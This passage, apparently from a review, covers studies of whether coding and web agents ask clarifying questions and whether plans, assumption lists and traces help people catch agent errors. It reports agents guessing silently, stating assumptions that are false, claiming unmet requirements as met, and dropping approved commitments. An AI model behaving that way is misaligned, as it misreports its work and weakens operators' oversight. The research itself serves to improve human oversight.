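*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on vague versions of 500 real bug reports. The agents didn't ask anything unless the researchers told them to. When the researchers required questions, performance improved by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it had with the full reports. Only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, were good at telling vague reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

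Stronger models also missed many gaps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, most with three to five gaps. Some tasks lacked a necessary fact, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be, and others had ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated person at any time. It had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded.

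With complete information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but only 35% of those in the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and 24% of those in the software tasks.

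An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would exhaust the operator. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine recall (R), the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision (P), the share of its questions that were relevant. The score, 2PR / (P + R), is low if either is low. An agent that covers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The best score was 57.5% on database tasks and 41.1% on software tasks.

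The researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't guess or look up, and it had to resolve all of them to pass. In everyday work, many gaps have a conventional answer that suits the operator well enough. So the pass rates exaggerate how often a missed question would ruin the result, but the recall figures still show that agents overlook a lot. In one common failure, the agent confidently believed something false and saw no gap, like an agent that is sure how search works. Agents may improve with training. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking good questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and practice on one kind of task helped with the other.

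The newest models ask more usefully but tend to stop too early. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then built the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models and passed 67% of the tasks. For two cheaper models, the researchers also tried the tasks with no questions and with complete requirements:

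| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a large difference, but the agents could have asked about much more. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

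Li and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep asking questions during the work, as Graphcoder recommends. When the two cheaper models could alternate between asking and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added after their first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, so many questions can probably come early.

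An agent needs to inspect its environment before it can ask good questions, but it can do so without building anything. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written database task, without access to the database or its documentation, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent in plan mode can already read the code and question the operator before it changes a file, so these results favour working in that order, even for someone who never wants to read the plan.

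The comparison in SWE-Clar leaves out the benefit Nadeem cares about most, because the simulated client had every requirement from the start and couldn't revise any after seeing the software. A bookmark site's owner might have no opinion about who should restore shared links until they try the Trash page and find a colleague's deleted bookmarks in it.

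## Whether listing assumptions helps people find an agent's errors

When an agent makes a wrong assumption instead of asking, the operator can still notice the mistake while checking the plan or the result. A list of assumptions is meant to make this easier. Researchers can test whether it does by giving people work with known errors, varying how they present the agent's account of that work, and counting the errors people catch.

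*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent mostly looked up information rather than writing software, so its answers were easier to check.

### What people missed in an ordinary trace

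The first study used Magentic-UI unmodified. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the web pages it visited. Participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they had other things to do while an agent worked. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

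Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have separate prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Errors were less common in the other tasks, occurring in five of ten completed recipe searches and one of nine pizza orders.

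Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the trace only if something seemed wrong, but a total based on an estimated ticket price looks much like one based on the actual price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

Some of the agent's choices had no single right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations, using the average, highest or weekend price. They had to know that the agent had picked a day before they could get the calculation they wanted.

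### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited text explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a list of requirements and assumptions. The requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, such as searching for trains on a Friday, and check marks showed which ones the agent had met. The assumptions were choices that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as assuming that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests.

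Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also reply that they didn't have enough information, which counted as the right response for some tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, their judgments were right 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the list. They took almost nine minutes per task with the list and about six and a half with each of the others.

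These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants may also have caught more errors with the list because they spent longer on each task.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process. For the aquarium, it might show the agent opening the website, finding the prices and comparing the totals. Those steps are sensible, but the mistake is in how the agent found one of the prices. The list of assumptions could show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant ranked it first for this reason, and thought the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

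Some participants found the list hard to follow without the sequence of events, and they turned to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

### The controlled test

The researchers then combined the list with the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found the necessary information, or a red cross if something contradicted it. The assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking an icon beside an item took the participant to the relevant passage in the trace and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. The display also had a short summary of the agent's work and links to the websites. One participant liked being able to see that the agent had chosen the most common breed of dog when other breeds were possible.

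Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. They said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

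| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time per task when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

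Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), corrected for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Four of the five intervals include zero, so those differences could be due to chance. They include the study's most encouraging result, the 41 seconds that participants saved when they caught an error. The interval for accuracy is also too wide to rule out a large benefit.

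The exception is the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers, and its interval only just excludes zero. The calculation also treats every judgement as independent, although a participant could contribute two, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

### How many errors people caught

The accuracy figures combine two skills, rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. The separate counts below are calculated from the published averages. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not report them in this form.

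Twelve people each made four judgements with each display, or 48 per display, half of them about wrong answers. An accuracy of 72.9% is therefore 35 correct judgements out of 48, and 77.1% is 37.

The results for the new display include no confidence rating or time for people who rejected a right answer, so evidently nobody did. Participants must have accepted all 24 right answers, which means they caught an error in the other 13 of their 37 correct judgements.

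With the ordinary trace, people who rejected a right answer reported an average confidence of 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, would produce these figures. That means participants accepted 22 of the 24 right answers, so the other 13 of their 35 correct judgments were errors they caught.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace: number | Average confidence | New display: number | Average confidence |
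|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |

The confidence ratings provide a check on the counts, because the ratings are whole numbers and must add up to a whole number in each row. For the ordinary trace, the row sums are 46, 40, 3 and 111, and the first two give averages of 46 / 13 = 3.54 and 40 / 11 = 3.64. The four sums total 200, and 200 / 48 = 4.17, the published overall average. For the new display, the sums are 55, 53 and 113, which total 221, and 221 / 48 = 4.60, also as published. The counts also reproduce the published average times for both displays.

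Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms, and whoever raised those had almost no confidence in them. The new display could still help people find errors. An increase in the true detection rate from 54% to 65% would add fewer than three catches in 24, which could easily go undetected in a test of this size.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, with averages of 5.05 and 3.64. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. An operator who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have found some of their mistakes with the ordinary trace, but this would have been little use with the new display. The groups are small, so the difference in confidence may not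 have disappeared as completely as these figures suggest.

### Why people may have become more confident

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. Participants could easily mistake a column of green marks for the result of an independent check. One participant complained that the marks didn't show how sure the agent was.

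A plausible list of assumptions can also have the same effect as a plausible process. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, but an assumption can make sense and still be false. The bookmark plan's assumption about search sounds reasonable, so an operator could accept it without looking at the code.

Participants also tended to check the parts where they could clearly tell whether the agent was right. They redid calculations and compared the text with the screenshots, but missed errors elsewhere. Someone who has confirmed four items on a list may feel they have checked the answer carefully, even if the mistake is in the fifth.

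The study can't separate these explanations because the new display added check marks, assumptions, highlights, a summary and links all at once. The results therefore don't show what a list of assumptions would do by itself. The same list without check marks might have made people less confident in wrong answers.

The test may have understated the benefits of the display. Many participants redid the task using the web, which would have helped them find errors with either display. Six participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life. This is plausible because the tasks weren't their own and each had a fixed answer. A parent in Seattle would immediately see that "the family lives outside Washington" was wrong, but a participant judging an imaginary family's request couldn't rely on that kind of personal knowledge.

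However, people prepared the list and highlights by hand. An agent that had to prepare its own might leave out the assumption that mattered.

### Showing the evidence directly

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested HANSEL, a display that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, restores the searches and filters it used, and highlights the relevant parts in red. It has no check marks or list of assumptions. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

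HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages and highlights, so researchers don't have to prepare them. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of two human annotators on 96 agent runs. The annotators considered about 80% of the model's selected pages relevant, and the model found 86% of all the relevant pages.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a standard chat display with source links for the other four. Both let them read the agent's full list of steps. If an answer was wrong, they had to submit the right one rather than just reject it.

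Participants reached the right answer in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% with the standard display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, a statistically significant difference.

Participants' average confidence also rose, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people became more confident in their mistakes. But the rise suggests that features other than check marks can also make people more confident without clearly making them more accurate. Some participants used HANSEL's pages as a starting point for their own investigation, while others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps.

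### Trust in plausible plans

These studies tested people's judgement of finished work, whereas *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people about plans that an agent had not yet carried out. The agent used GPT-3.5 to divide six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, into numbered steps and substeps. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. All participants said whether they trusted the plans to produce the right result, but only some could edit them first.

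The clearest failure was a plan to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per main step, as participants had learned in a tutorial. The agent therefore missed one of the transactions every time it used the original plan. Yet 80% to 89% of the people who could only read this plan trusted it, depending on whether they would later supervise the agent as it carried out the plan.

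Even fewer people distrusted the flawed plan for booking a television repair, between 3% and 10% of those who could only read it. But He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it had any missing or wrong detail, and some of these plans still worked. Without supervision, the agent completed the repair booking correctly 44% of the time and the credit card payment 78% of the time. It was therefore reasonable for many people to trust the credit card plan. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust because it always failed.

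Editing did not make people's trust more accurate. Some participants fixed the currency plan, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got the right result. Others damaged correct plans. The three good plans fell from 5 on a five-point quality scale to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing.

These plans listed steps rather than assumptions, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. The experiment shows that people can read a numbered plan, have the chance to correct it, and still miss what is wrong. An entry such as "I assume that one step can include two transactions" might have helped, but the agent would have had to identify that assumption first.

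### Assumptions that people can edit

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) built three AI tools that stated their assumptions and wrote code to analyse data. One tool listed its assumptions in bullet points that the user could not edit, then wrote all the code. The other two let the user edit the assumptions first, one for the whole analysis and the other step by step.

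Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each tool. Every task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. For example, one task asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the AI failed to remove dramas whose genre was listed as "Unknown". The tool displayed a table of values beside its assumptions about the genre column, and one participant noticed the problem in that table and corrected the assumption.

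Participants told the researcher when they thought the result was right. If an error remained, the researcher gave them a hint. They needed 13 hints with the fixed assumptions, 10 when they could edit assumptions for the whole analysis, and 8 when they could edit them step by step. Editing may help, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.61). The time people took didn't differ significantly between the tools either.

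People still felt more in control with the editable assumptions and found the results easier to check. One participant said that with a fixed list they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Editing may encourage people to question an assumption, but this experiment was too small to show that they found more errors.

The experiment tested whether it helps to make the list of assumptions editable. It did not test whether listing assumptions helps, because all three tools listed them. The editable versions also let users ask questions about a line of code or run a separate query on the data, and some of the apparent benefit may have come from these features.

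### When the error is visible

Structure has helped more clearly in tests where people could find the error in the material they were given. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 125 university students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asked for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The researchers planted errors in solutions, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats.

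| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text shown one step at a time, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of quantities and calculations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The first column is therefore weak evidence of whether students could tell good solutions from bad ones. Identifying the faulty step is a stronger test, and students using any of the three structured formats did significantly better on it than students using plain text. However, the paper reports exactly the same overall test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and time, probably through a copying error, so its statistical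 results need some caution.

The diagram did best in this experiment, while the flowchart did worst in the Microsoft study. The students' diagram included every quantity and calculation, so the error appeared somewhere in it. The Microsoft flowchart showed only the agent's main actions, so a box for finding a ticket price would look the same whether the agent had found the price or made it up.

People also answer questions about an agent's work more accurately when the trace has a clear structure. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's trace into a diagram of its actions. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the agent's ordinary logs, and took an average of 44 seconds per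 question with VibeTrace, compared with 100 with the logs. AgentGUI's users also found facts in a trace faster than people using a standard viewer.

The questions told participants what to look for, and VibeTrace marks failed actions in red. This makes it easy to find a command that didn't work. But VibeTrace wouldn't mark the bookmark plan's mistake about search, because every command could succeed.

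## What developers check when the plan is structured

An operator reading a plan can still get the agent to change it, unlike someone judging a finished answer. Felder and colleagues had sixteen developers plan one feature with their tool, Waypoint, which lists assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria as separate entries, and another with an ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, the developers asked for more tests and made more corrections to how the software should behave. They also took more than twice as long. They felt more ready to let the agent start work, but did not show that they understood more.

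### How the experiment worked

All 16 participants used coding agents at least weekly, but only half used plan mode often or always. Fourteen had five years of experience or less. None of the participants knew the code of Karakeep, the bookmark manager they worked on. One task was to let users delete and restore bookmarks, and the other was to let them arrange bookmarks by hand within a list. Both tasks came from Karakeep's unresolved issues, so the agent couldn't reproduce a solution from its training data.

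Each task came with a ticket that specified what the feature had to do and what to leave out. For example, the ticket for restoring bookmarks excluded shared lists, so nobody had to ask who may restore a shared bookmark. A one-line request leaves the agent more to guess, so an everyday plan may contain more to check than these did.

Every participant used both tools, so the researchers could compare each person's results with one tool to their results with the other. Because people know a codebase better in their second session, and one task may be harder than the other, the researchers counterbalanced the sessions. Half the participants started with Waypoint and half with plan mode, and each tool was paired equally often with each task. Half used Claude Code and half used Codex, and everyone kept the same agent for both sessions.

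Participants revised each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out reliably by itself. They could read the code and try the running application as they worked. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire and answered three quiz questions from memory. They wrote no code and never saw what the agents later built.

### What people asked the agent to change

People often put several requests into one chat message, while Waypoint lets them attach a comment to each passage. To make the two comparable, Felder and colleagues split every message and comment into parts the agent could handle separately. This gave 83 requests with Waypoint and 54 with plan mode, including questions and expressions of approval. The hourly rates below are based on the average review length.

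| Purpose of the request | Waypoint | Plan mode | Waypoint, per hour | Plan mode, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Choice of implementation | 6 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
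| Steering the agent or session | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Approval of a particular point | 8 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| **All** | **83** | **54** | **17.3** | **24.7** |

Requests about the plan's presentation or the running of the session made up 20 of the 54 requests (37%) with plan mode, but only nine of 83 (11%) with Waypoint. This is an advantage for Waypoint, whose format already organised the plan, because asking for a plan to be reorganised doesn't improve the software.

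Requests about tests and evidence rose from 11% of the total to 24%. Waypoint showed participants a list of acceptance criteria, which they changed eight times. People are more likely to ask for a test when they are looking at a list of tests. That is a good reason to show them a list, but the increase doesn't mean participants noticed more of the agent's mistakes.

The share of requests about required behaviour rose only from 13% to 18%. Some of these requests dealt with the kind of choice that a prose plan can hide. One person using Waypoint asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the Trash for 30 days and for the page to show how many days remained. But people raised important points in plan mode too. One participant asked that deleted bookmarks keep their entries in both of Karakeep's search indexes without appearing in search results.

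Participants sent the plan back for revision 21 times with each tool, making about four requests per revision in Waypoint and between two and three in plan mode. Excluding requests about running the session, the accepted plans reflected 73 of 81 Waypoint requests and 38 of 46 plan-mode requests. Most of the rest were questions that the agent answered without changing the plan. An agent this compliant would probably adopt a mistaken correction too, as Leth found when challenging points that the agent had right.

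These counts are fairly rough. The researchers who built Waypoint also sorted the requests into categories, and they could easily tell which tool each request came from. They report no significance test. One talkative participant can add many requests, and seven of the 32 sessions contained none.

### How much the extra time explains

Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode, a statistically significant difference (p = .001). Fourteen of the 16 participants took longer with Waypoint.

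Over 16 sessions, these averages come to 288 minutes with Waypoint and about 131 with plan mode. Participants made 83 requests with Waypoint, or 0.29 per minute, and 54 with plan mode, or 0.41 per minute. The rate was therefore about 30% lower with Waypoint.

The extra time could account for the whole increase in requests about required behaviour, because developers made them at almost the same rate with either tool. Time on its own is less likely to explain the increase in requests about tests, which were still about 50% more frequent per minute with Waypoint.

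However, the rates probably make Waypoint look worse than it was. The 18.0 minutes include time participants spent waiting for the agent to revise the plan. People also tend to raise the obvious points first, so later minutes would produce fewer requests with any tool. At their rate, plan-mode users would have made about 119 requests in 18 minutes, but they had already stopped because they were satisfied. Writing comments also takes time, so a long session can be a result of having many requests as well as a cause.

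Participants chose how long to spend, and Waypoint may have given them a reason to keep going. Researchers could test whether the format does anything beyond encouraging people to spend longer by asking plan-mode users to keep looking for problems for the full 18 minutes.

### What people felt and what they knew

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each tool from 1 to 5.

| Statement, in brief | Waypoint | Plan mode | p |
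|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to give feedback on specific parts | 4.71 | 2.86 | .002 |
| In control | 4.13 | 3.25 | .004 |
| Confident about the next steps | 4.31 | 3.63 | .005 |
| Trust the planning tool | 3.81 | 3.25 | .029 |
| Able to judge the plan's assumptions | 3.81 | 3.13 | .031 |
| Would let the agent carry out this plan by itself | 3.88 | 3.38 | .035 |

The results for feedback and control are the clearest, because nobody rated plan mode higher on either. The difference in readiness to let the agent proceed is smaller, totaling eight points across 16 people, or an average of half a point per person.

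The researchers tested at least 25 questionnaire items separately and describe no correction for multiple tests. If the tools were equally good, about one item in 25 would fall below p = .05 by chance. Many more did, so people clearly preferred Waypoint overall. But the simplest correction for 25 tests would lower the threshold to .002, and the results for assumptions and readiness are far from meeting it.

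Participants did not rate Waypoint's plans as significantly more correct. They also reported no significant difference in how well they understood what the plan would change and why, or in whether they could explain it to a colleague. But when Felder and colleagues asked them to choose between the tools, 15 of 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. A forced choice can reveal a small advantage that doesn't show up in separate ratings, but it can also lead people to name the tool they liked better.

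The quiz showed no significant difference either, but it was a weak test. Two of its three questions were about how Karakeep's code works, which participants could have learned with either tool, and only one was about the plan they had just accepted. A significant difference on that question alone would have required at least six of the 16 participants to get it right with Waypoint and wrong with plan mode, and nobody to do the reverse. Waypoint could therefore have improved participants' understanding of their plans considerably without the quiz detecting it.

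### Justified delegation or unearned confidence

Felder and colleagues don't think the quiz result shows that participants approved too readily. Their idea of justified delegation doesn't require an operator to understand the whole codebase, as long as the operator can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence.

Suppose the owner of the bookmark site reads that the agent hasn't checked how search works, and that it will delete a bookmark and then search for it before finishing. Even if the owner couldn't say which file contains the search code, they have a good reason to let the agent proceed, because they know what is uncertain and how they will find out. A quiz about the code wouldn't measure this, so the owner's approval can be better founded even if their quiz score doesn't change.

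But people could also become more willing to approve a plan because it looks thorough. Waypoint's plans list sources, reasons and rejected options, and an operator who has left five comments and seen the agent act on all of them will feel in control, though the remaining assumptions could still be false. Confidence also rose in the Microsoft study, even among people who had accepted wrong answers.

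Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving people both sound and faulty plans. If Waypoint helps people delegate for good reasons, they should be more willing to approve the sound plans and less willing to approve the faulty ones. If it only makes plans look better, they should be more willing to approve both. This experiment had no planted errors, and the software that agents later built from all 32 plans passed the researchers' tests, so by that measure none of the plans was faulty.

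People's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy when they check technical claims written by a model. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that, much like acceptance criteria, check whether a function has done its job. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 out of 5.

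One of the paper's examples is a plausible but wrong assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it ignores identical numbers, which have a difference of zero. It also checks nothing when the function returns false. In a follow-up study, programmers often compared assertions phrase by phrase with the function's description, which makes such faults easy to overlook.

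Plain-English explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. With poor explanations, they were more confident than with none (4.25 against 3.99) and less accurate than with good ones. This is a concern for Waypoint, because its agent writes both the criteria and the reasons for its decisions. Asking for more tests helps only if the tests check the right thing, and people may not be able to tell whether they do.

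Taking part in planning doesn't always make people more confident, though. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who helped plan found the work more mentally demanding, and the researchers concluded that being involved in planning and execution lowered people's confidence in their decisions. Waypoint's users reported more confidence and no significant difference in workload, perhaps because they could leave the editing to the agent. They changed the plan's text directly only twice.

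### What else differed between the tools

Waypoint differs from plan mode in much more than its labelled entries. The agent followed different planning instructions, so the plans had different content, and participants read and commented on them in a different display. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to Waypoint as a whole and not to any single feature.

The comment tools alone could explain much of the difference in feedback. One participant said the most helpful thing was not having to copy part of the plan into the chat, and a plan doesn't need labelled assumptions for that. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code now opens the plan as an ordinary Markdown document in which the operator can write comments. A fairer test of structure would let both groups comment this way and give them the same information, as labelled entries for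 one group and running prose for the other.

Participants may also have favoured Waypoint because it was new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically, but one was labelled "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" product, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. The label had less effect on how well people performed.

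People also tend to favor a tool if they think the person asking about it made it. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 450 interviews in Bangalore, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology they believed the interviewer had developed. Waypoint's creators ran its evaluation, and they describe a tutorial for Waypoint but none for plan mode, so participants could probably guess which tool the researchers hoped would do better.

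These biases probably don't explain all of the results. Fifteen of 16 participants found it easier to give feedback with Waypoint, and an obvious feature of the tool explains why. Participants were also more ready to let the agent proceed, but that result is harder to trust because the increase was only about 15% and could have come from a general liking for the tool.

### Longer tests of understanding

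A more thorough quiz can detect differences in understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function did or how the page would change if a line were different. Students who used the agent scored much lower.

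Those students also reported weaker understanding, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. So people may choose a tool even when they know they understand less with it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that programmers' ratings of their own understanding broadly agreed with a measure based on how quickly they worked through altered code. These findings give some support to self-ratings of understanding. In the Waypoint experiment, however, ratings of feedback and control clearly rose, but separate ratings of understanding did not differ significantly.

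The best evidence that a structured record can improve understanding comes from another tool, Aporia. Its agent asks yes-or-no questions about the feature being built, up to five at a time, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. Each answer is added to a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit, and the agent writes a set of tests for each entry. Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers each build one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code. The comparison is fairer than Waypoint's because both tools used the same model and had neutral names, and participants had a tutorial for each.

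After each task, participants described the rules their software followed, without looking at the code or the application. For the page showing a conference paper, they had to say which users could see the file, the authors' names, the reviews and so on. The researchers put each description into a grid and compared it with what the code did. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper's PDF.

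Participants described about the same number of rules with each tool, averaging 11 with Aporia and 10 with Claude Code. On average, 4.7% of the rules were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code, or roughly seven and 18 wrong rules across all participants. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the task and its order, estimates a 79% reduction. This is larger than the averages suggest, but the difference is significant either way.

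This is a better measure than Waypoint's quiz because it covers many details of what each person had built. But Aporia also combines several features. Besides reading a list of decisions, its users made about three times as many decisions as they did with Claude Code, mostly by answering questions. People tend to remember choices they have made themselves, so the result supports asking people about decisions as much as recording them. Even so, one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

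Participants rated the Decision Bank the highest of all the features, and they went back to it to check what they had chosen. They paid much less attention to the tests the tools wrote. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always look at them, and one found them too wordy to verify. Waypoint's users asked for 20 tests and pieces of evidence, but they may also have expected the agent to run the checks and never planned to read them.

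## Whether the record matches what the agent assumed and did

An agent writes its own plan, list of assumptions and report of the finished work, and each can be wrong. On the bookmark site, the agent might fail to list its assumption that search reads directly from the database. It might mark the search criterion as met without running a search. It might also write code that deletes bookmarks after 14 days even though the operator changed the waiting period in the plan to 30.

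The broken promise about 30 days is the easiest to catch, because the operator's request predates the work and anyone can compare the code with it. They can also run the search to see whether the criterion is met. But nobody has a complete list of the agent's assumptions to compare with the list the agent wrote.

### Whether agents carried out the approved plans

Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans their participants had accepted. Each run used the model that had written the plan and started from a clean copy of the bookmark manager, and nobody intervened. They also ran the tasks 16 times without a plan. They then tested whether the software did what the tickets required, with 15 tests for deleting and restoring bookmarks and 13 for arranging them in a list. All 48 runs passed every test.

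In one of those runs, the agent worked from a plan written in plan mode but stopped after the server's part of the feature, leaving out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Its code also failed type checking, an automatic check for places where a program mixes up kinds of data. The run still passed because the tests covered the database and the server's functions, but not the pages people see or the background programs that update search.

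Every run passed the test, so these results can't show whether a good plan is better than a bad one, or than no plan at all. The detailed tickets also left less for the agents to guess. When the task is clear and the agent is capable, a plan may add little to the behaviour the ticket asks for, but it could still matter for anything an operator adds while reviewing the plan.

The researchers therefore traced 51 commitments, which were participants' requests that had become part of an accepted plan and could be checked in the finished work. Of these, 22 concerned the software's behaviour, 18 tests or evidence, and 11 how to build the feature.

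| Result | Waypoint | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Runs that added tests | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Average number of tests added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
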